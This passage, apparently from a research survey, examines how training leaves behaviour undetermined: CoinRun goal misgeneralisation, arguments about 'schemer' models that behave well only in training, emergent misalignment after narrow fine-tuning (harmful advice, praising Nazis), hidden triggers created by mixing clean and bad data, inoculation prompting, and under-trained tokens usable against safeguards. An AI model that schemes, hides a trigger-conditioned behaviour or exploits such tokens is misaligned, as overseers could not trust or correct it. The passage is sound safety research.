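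The two papers also measure different things. Chang, Wang and Sun calculate the ratio of a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image to its sensitivity to fine detail, and treat a higher ratio as a stronger preference for simplicity. As they made one model's activation function smoother, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on how much the output varies between one image and another, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout, so the model became simpler by the first measure but not by the older one.

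### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether agents trained this way can cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward in every level.

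In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

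An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, and show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their company, Aligned AI, was promoting its own remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate goals.

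Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agent touched the visible coin slightly more often than this, so the coin may have had some effect on its behavior.

### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. Randomizing the coin in more of the levels reduced the misses further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere.

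Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often somewhere else.

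In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games, each with an intended goal and a proxy, a different goal that earns the same reward in most training levels. They measured what share of the training levels must distinguish the two goals before ordinary training produces an agent that follows the intended one. The share was about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every game.

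They also prove that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 1 and a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. Strictly, the proxy is then no longer a completion, because some training levels contradict it.

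Their remedy is to choose training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese then gets more and more levels with the cheese away from the corner. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two rules. The most advanced version worked in all three games with as few as one such level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best reward for each level. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. All versions also need someone to specify the correct reward for the unusual levels.

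In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent had to cross a small grid with lava to reach a goal square. Its policy was a decision tree that the researchers could read, so they saw before any further test that it had not learned to look for the goal. The agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava, and training on randomised grids fixed this. They call the fault goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a capability failure.

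### Is "run right" simpler?

Simplicity can explain why the CoinRun agent learned to run right only if there is evidence, other than the agent having learned it, that running right is the simpler rule. Armstrong and colleagues write that an AI trained on ambiguous data "selects the simplest goal compatible with the data", but give no measure of simplicity. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and write only that running right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn".

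There is an independent argument that running right is the simpler rule. The screen shows only part of a level, so an agent looking for the coin must run right until the coin comes into view, then recognise it and change course. Running right leaves out those last two steps, so it is simpler by any measure that counts the parts of a rule, just as the AND of A and D is simpler than the full test for a 9. However, the same kind of argument led to the wrong prediction for the AND of 20 bits, where the transformer kept using five bits that it could have left out.

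A direct test of whether reaching the end is easier to learn than getting the coin would be to train one agent with the coin in random places and another with no coin and a reward for reaching the end. If the second learned much faster, "easier to learn" would have a meaning that did not depend on the disputed experiment. Langosco and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They also suggest that an agent might learn a proxy because opportunities to pursue it come up more often. In one of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests, which outnumbered the keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

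The agent might also have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right, since the coin always lay next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two outputs had learned different rules from the same rewards. Perhaps this is because the agent could do well by choosing nearly the same action all the time, while the critic needed a landmark to recognise when the reward was close. Anyone measuring the simplicity of the learned rule would have to specify which output they mean.

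Colour and shape are a clearer test, because neither is obviously simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the reverse in a much larger experiment. The researchers trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, training some on one object and then another. They then gave the agents pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never seen together, and recorded which object they reached first. Shape generally mattered more than colour, crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest. Both studies used convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, so colour cannot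 be simpler than shape for such networks in general.

Brown and Young then built a model to predict the agents' choices. It gives each feature a salience, which determines how quickly an agent comes to value that feature, and it allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. They fitted its 57 parameters for all the agents together. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on a single object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects in sequence, and did better than the alternatives they tried.

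This avoids the circularity, because the salience values come from some agents and predict the behaviour of others. Of these experiments with agents, this one comes closest to an independent measure. But the values still come from watching what agents learn. They describe one type of network in one kind of maze, with each agent trained only once, so nobody could have used them to predict what the CoinRun agent would do.

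### Two goals that fit the same training

The problem is more serious if a model can tell whether it is being trained. One model might do what its trainers want because that is its goal. Another might have a different goal and behave well in training only because it expects this to serve that goal later, for instance by preventing its trainers from changing it. The two models are completions of the same data. They give the same outputs throughout training and differ only on inputs that lead the second model to conclude that good behaviour no longer serves its goal.

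The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a schemer. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training would produce one, assuming the models have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. Two of the arguments he examines concern how training selects among completions.

According to the counting argument, many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but few goals match what the trainers want. Unless training specifically favours those few, the possibility that it produces schemers deserves serious weight. Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument, which does not claim that training is equally likely to produce every goal. This version still assumes that training does not strongly select against schemers.

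According to the simplicity argument, training can give a schemer whichever goal is simplest, because almost any goal can motivate scheming. The trainers' goal, by contrast, may be complicated. The argument assumes that training favours models with short descriptions, and that a goal is a distinct part of a model with a length of its own. Carlsmith doubts that the advantage is large. A capable model already has a concept of what its trainers want, so its goal only has to point to that concept. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, which is very little in a model with billions of parameters. A schemer also needs extra computation to reason about its training.

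Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new inputs than fit it and succeed. The networks trained on seven-bit truth tables illustrate their point by beating chance on simple targets. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of functions of a given kind does not predict what training finds, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

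The reply shows that training is more likely to produce some functions than others, but not that the completion people intended is a likely one. The open rows in those tables were scattered among the known ones. The situations in which a schemer would misbehave are more like the levels where the coin was moved, because training leaves out all of them. CoinRun is not evidence of scheming either, because the agent ran right both in training and afterwards.

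Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied to Belrose and Pope by arguing for counting programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. This count already favours simple functions, so it correctly predicts that networks generalise, and the question of scheming remains open.

Suppose that each extra bit in a model's description halves the chance that training produces it. If there are 2ⁿ possible schemer goals, specifying one takes about n bits, so each has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and their total weight is 1. With this change, the number of goals cancels out of the argument, as the number of complex functions did in the seven-bit tables.

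The two remaining lengths are g, the number of bits needed to specify the trainers' goal, and m, the number needed to specify the reasoning that makes a schemer behave well in training. Schemers are then 2^(g−m) times as likely as the model the trainers want. If g is 50 and m is 30, the odds are about a million to one in favour of schemers, and swapping the two values makes them about a million to one against. Nobody has measured either length, and both depend on what the model has already learned to represent.

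Training may not follow this rule. Predictions based on how common each function is among random networks worked fairly well for seven-bit tables, but Brown and Young's agents kept valuing features of the first object they had trained on, even when the second object did not share them. A model's goals may therefore depend on what it learns first. The effect was modest, though, since a version of Brown and Young's predictive model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

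In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that training selects for behaviour, so it cannot by itself separate motives that lead to the same behaviour. Predicting which motive a model ends up with therefore requires an assumption about which motives are likely in the first place, such as that simpler motives are more likely.

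Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part of a model. In their view, a goal is a summary of many learned behaviours, so it makes little sense to ask how long its description is. The CoinRun agent fits this view, because its actions and its critic's values pointed to different goals. Brown and Young's agents fit it less well. The researchers fitted a single score for each object using some of the pairs of objects. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although training had done nothing to make the choices consistent. None of these agents had to reason about its own training, so the experiments provide no estimate of m.

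## Language models: narrow fine-tuning and untrained tokens

The CoinRun agent learned one game and was tested on slightly changed versions of it. A language model has to answer questions on any topic, so a short round of extra training covers almost none of the questions it could be asked. In 2025, researchers found that such training can make the model's answers to the other questions harmful.

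A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers pretrain it on a huge body of text, then train it to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. Unlike the networks that completed truth tables, the model already produces an answer to every prompt before fine-tuning starts. The new examples replace some of those answers but do not specify what happens to the rest.

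### Insecure code and harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

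The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

Betley's team also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the effect, because the second kind of control model learned from the same code.

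The insecure-code examples don't cover medicine or politics. They are consistent with a model that behaves badly everywhere and with one that writes bad code but otherwise answers as before. Rates of 6% and 20% mean that the fine-tuned model followed neither pattern consistently, but its answers outside coding had clearly changed.

OpenAI researchers found the same effect with other training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to get money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

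Wang and colleagues saw similar misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than weaken a model's safety training. That version already gave some harmful answers before fine-tuning, mostly in a few narrow areas, and fine-tuning spread them more broadly.

### A smaller change to the weights

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training favours the general solution. To limit the misalignment, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They then compared general and narrow misalignment by how large a weight change each required and how stable each was.

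According to a summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the general solution needed a smaller change and was more stable than the narrower one. The penalty held training to the narrower solution and suppressed broad misalignment, but a little further training without it brought the misalignment back.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested a KL penalty calculated on the fine-tuning examples themselves. It prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, presumably because the penalty directly discourages the bad answers in those examples. It also interfered with learning a harmless arithmetic task whose answers differed from those the original model would give. A penalty calculated on other topics would avoid this conflict, since it would in effect specify that the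 model should keep its old answers on those topics.

Soligo and colleagues measure a solution's simplicity by its distance from the starting weights. This is more like counting the edits to an existing circuit than counting the gates in a finished one, as a logic minimiser does. Which solution needs fewer edits depends on what the model already contains. If it has an internal switch for harmful answers in general, fine-tuning can turn that on with a small adjustment. Giving harmful answers only in code would need an additional condition.

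### What the model had already linked

Wang and colleagues looked for such a switch with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them.

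Reinforcement learning gave Wang and colleagues another reason to think the switch existed beforehand. Training a model to imitate 6,000 bad answers gives it a lot of information about how to be bad. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each answer, yet rewarding wrong answers still made reasoning models broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

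Nadaf found a similar structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same response twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated topics, including code, and reduced each set of differences to four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four sets of directions overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

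Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing them also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the examples were supposed to teach, so it may have kept the model from learning that behaviour at all, rather than only keeping it from spreading to other topics.

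Nadaf studied a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the link between topics could have come from that training instead of from pretraining. Two other papers point to pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through pretraining and found that directions for traits such as "evil" formed within the first 0.22%. Those early directions could still steer the finished model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that cause misalignment in four open models. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains and domination.

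The more direct test is to change what the model learned earlier and see whether the spread changes. Anthropic researchers did this for models that learned to reward hack, or cheat on their tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that they trained models on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and that this eliminated the emergent misalignment.

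In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an artificial language, which gave them complete control over pretraining. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, and the researchers labelled one of them "misaligned". Including more misaligned answers in pretraining made misalignment spread more widely after fine-tuning on a hard task, but had little effect after fine-tuning on an easy one. Neither kind of answer is harmful in itself, so the experiment only concerns how a habit spreads.

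A result in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) seems to count against the explanation. The paper tested models whose pretraining included more text about AI systems behaving well. These models behaved better before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets made all of them misaligned. Examples of good behaviour may do little to separate one kind of bad behaviour from another, whereas the Anthropic documents were written for that purpose.

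These results make the simplicity explanation more specific. Behaving badly everywhere is the simpler rule for a model that already treats bad code and bad advice as the work of the same sort of author, but not for every possible learner. The educational examples fit this account, because a stated teaching purpose explains the flawed code without a malicious author. The difference was less clear in Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, where models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

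### Misalignment that fades with distance

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil persona. The researchers took 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity and its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

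The researchers calculated this from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to three of the four datasets, and this could explain part of the relationship. But the relationship also held for the insecure-code data, where open-ended prompts did not tend to be closer.

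Li and colleagues then rewrote the training data in a different format but kept the content. They turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and insecure code into conversational recommendations. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tried to reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on insecure code. This raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism shared by all such models.

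Askin and colleagues likewise found that the kind of request mattered more than the subject. A model trained to give bad tutoring in one field tended to give bad tutoring in others, but was less affected when asked to summarise or criticise a text. The length of the training answers can also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment and seemed at first to reverse it with only 40 good examples, after which the model resisted a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths equal, they could misalign the model again.

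These models therefore ended up between behaving badly everywhere and behaving badly only in code. Li and colleagues measured distance using the original model's activity, so their results still fit the view that simplicity depends on the model. Because they took this measurement before fine-tuning, it avoids the circularity that weakened the explanations of the CoinRun agent. It predicts which prompts the misalignment will affect, but does not explain why training produces a broad change.

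### Clean examples that strengthen a hidden rule

The original tests of the educational control did not include prompts that resembled its training data. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapping. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

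Mixing bad examples with good ones can have a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, because the ordinary recipes had taught it to limit harmful behavior to contexts involving fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

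In these cases, the good examples at least reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found bad examples that had little or no effect until the researchers added good ones. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

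The table compares this with an experiment on reward hacking and one on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger is the feature that appears only in the bad examples:

| Trigger | Behaviour measured | Trigger present, no clean examples | Trigger present, clean examples added | Trigger absent, clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name Michael | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
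| An instruction to pass the grading script | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| A white patch in the corner | reads 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The digit experiment shows most clearly how this works. The bad examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. A network could learn that the patch means 7, or that the shapes of 0 to 4 now mean 7. Adding the same digits without the patch and with their correct labels rules out the second. The network then applied the patch rule to 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training. When the added examples were instead correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the error fell to 6.2%, so extra data alone did not cause the effect.

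Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model, in which training attributes the behaviour partly to the task and partly to the trigger. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger occurs without the task is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

Here p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the bad one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that c is much larger, because a name is a small part of a prompt and attributing the bad examples to it requires a bigger adjustment. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

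The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers chose those constants for illustration, so its closeness to the measured 72% is little evidence that it is correct. The formula also doesn't explain why one model did learn to answer in German from 50,000 bad examples with no clean ones. All the language models in these experiments were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

In a circuit too, specifying the output for some inputs can change it for others. The smallest circuit for recognising a 9 tests only A and D, and it outputs 1 for both 13 and 15. If the designer specifies a 0 for 13, the circuit must also test B, which changes its output for 15 to 0 even though the designer specified nothing for 15. Clarke and colleagues' bad examples and clean examples could each pass a safety test on their own, but the mixture produced a rule that neither test would reveal.

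### Inoculation prompting

If the educational request kept the damage from spreading, developers might add a similar explanation to any training data with an unwanted side effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this by starting every training example with a sentence that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They removed the sentence when they tested the model.

Their first example used mathematics questions answered in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits, which it carried over to unrelated conversations. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish but mostly without capitals. The researchers could therefore choose which habit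 spread without changing the training answers. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a similar test with playful, brief answers, in which the model kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, reward hacking or a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A sentence had to describe the unwanted behaviour to work. One saying that the model often wrote code with subtle errors was effective, but a nearly identical sentence that didn't mention errors was not.

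The researchers think the instruction works by making the bad answers less surprising to the model. Training changes the weights in proportion to how badly the model predicts each example. If the instruction already leads the model to expect Spanish, a Spanish answer produces little error, so training does little to make the model use Spanish more in general. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on a made-up fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact. Inoculation therefore depends on associations the model has already learned, as the misalignment itself seems to.

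Inoculation also changes which inputs the fine-tuning data cover. Every training example contains the instruction, so prompts without it fall outside the data, and the model mostly keeps its old behaviour on them. But Tan and colleagues could still produce misalignment with prompts that resemble the instruction, such as "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" had this effect on inoculated models, though not on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

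They also tried inoculation on a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs when the test left the instruction out. When the test included it, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates, so the model responded to the wording more than the meaning. A different inoculation instruction had far fewer of these side effects.

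The remaining misalignment is smaller when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. GPT-4.1 trained this way on deliberately wrong trivia answers was misaligned in about 12% of cases under the inoculation instruction, compared with about 22% when another model wrote the answers. The misalignment disappeared under instructions that were only similar to the inoculation instruction or opposite to it. Another open model did not benefit in the same way.

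Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation with other defences and were less positive than Tan and colleagues about its drawbacks. Inoculation worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters but less well on one with 7 billion, and it also partly prevented the narrow behaviour. They preferred to mix in ordinary examples, choosing those that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. They did not test whether this leaves a hidden trigger, a risk that Clarke and colleagues' results raise for any mixture of good and bad data.

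### Tokens that training almost never used

In all these cases, the model's existing associations helped determine its behavior on inputs the new data didn't cover. But a model may have no associations for some tokens in its vocabulary, because they hardly ever appeared in any of its training data.

This happens because developers usually build the vocabulary separately, from a smaller collection of text. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so a username that is common in that collection can become a single token. If the developers then train the model on text that rarely contains the username, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model doesn't learn how to use it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) confirmed that this token is under-trained in the open model GPT-J.

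A model represents each token by a list of numbers called its input vector. Training adjusts this vector only when the token appears in the text. If it never appears, the vector stays near its starting value, like a register that nobody reset. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and can pull an unused vector towards zero. Either way, the rest of the network receives a vector it was not trained to handle.

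Land and Bartolo used this to search for such tokens without access to the training data. They ranked each model's tokens by the size of their input vectors, or by a related measure for models that use the same vectors for input and output. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, which is easy for a normal token. A token counted as under-trained if its probability of coming next never reached 1%. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the size of a token's vector closely followed how often the token appeared in that data.

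| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo split text into tokens the same way. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the model's own training data. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary with different training data, and their model ended up with far more under-trained tokens. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones.

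Land and Bartolo distinguish under-trained tokens from "unreachable" ones, which the software that splits text into tokens can never produce. An unreachable token is a true don't-care as long as that software stays the same. But a user can produce an under-trained token by typing the right characters, and the model can then output an invented answer or garbled text. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards.

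Simplicity bias does little to predict a model's output on an unused token, because training has neither connected the token's input vector to anything nor trained the network to ignore it. The output depends on where the vector started, what weight decay did to it, and how the other weights respond to it. By contrast, a network trained with x₂ held constant could ignore x₂, and a model fine-tuned on insecure code had learned associations that could guide its answers to other questions.

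The same tokens behave much more regularly as outputs than as inputs. The model almost never receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as input during training, but at every training step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including those that are never the right answer. Training therefore pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in roughly the same direction, and the model learns to give them very low probabilities.

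## Detecting undecided inputs and specifying answers for them in trained models

Training gives unused tokens a low probability, which is in effect a specified answer. Developers can also specify answers deliberately, but they first have to find out which inputs their data leave undecided. A model's confidence is a poor guide to this, as the networks trained on stacked digits and photographs showed.

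### Training models to differ

Turpin's crude check and the X-propagation tools look for hidden don't-cares by trying both values of an X. A trained model contains no X, but researchers can train several models that fit the same data and differ on other inputs. If two of them give different answers for an input, the data did not determine the answer.

Training has to penalise similarity between copies of a network, because copies that differ only in their starting weights tend to rely on the same easy feature, as Shah and colleagues found.

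Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, do this with gradients. A model's gradient lists how strongly its output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. If two models rely on the same pixels, their gradients overlap. Training minimises

(errors of all the models on the training data) + λ × (overlap of their gradients, summed over all pairs of models),

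where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every model still has to give the right answers on the training examples. But their outputs respond to different changes, so their answers drift apart as the input moves away from those examples.

The researchers tested this on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to determine the class. They trained 32 models and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached when only one of the four pictures was informative:

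| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty | Trained on this picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Colour photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used the digit and did no better than chance on the other pictures. When trained with the penalty, different models specialised in different pictures.

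The gains were smaller on more natural images. One task was to recognise activities in new surroundings, such as ice climbing when the training photographs showed rock climbing. The best of 64 models raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues picked that model by its test score, so 67.1% is what a perfect choice among the models would achieve.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled images

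Two methods from 2022 also use unlabelled images of the kind the model will meet later. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call theirs D-BAT. It trains a first model in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. For two classes, the second model minimises

(error on the training data) + α × (sum of A over the unlabelled images), with A = −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

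Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the first class, and α sets the weight of the disagreement. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first model is certain, A is 0 when the second is certain of the opposite, is 0.69 when the second is undecided, and grows without limit as the second comes to agree.

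Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that disagreement alone does not guarantee a different feature. A second model can disagree with the first on every unlabelled image by reversing its answers, while still relying on the same feature. Their method, DivDis, gives one network two outputs, called heads, and trains them to be statistically independent on the unlabelled images, so that one head's answer carries no information about the other's. If the four combinations of digit and photograph are equally common in those images, a head that relies on the digit and a head that relies on the photograph agree on half of them and disagree on the other half, as independence requires.

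Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when distinguishing the training images from the unlabelled ones is easier than learning a second feature. The second model could then keep the first model's rule for training images and reverse it for everything else.

The choice of unlabelled images matters a great deal. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT models on three tasks. In the first two, the digit is misleading and the other half of the image determines the class:

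| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT with unlabelled test images | D-BAT with other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit stacked on a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit stacked on a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the cars and trucks, the gain shrank from 23 points to 8 when the "other" images showed digits stacked on things such as frogs and cats. The method therefore works best for developers who already have examples of the inputs they are worried about. On photographs of household and office items, the method made almost no difference.

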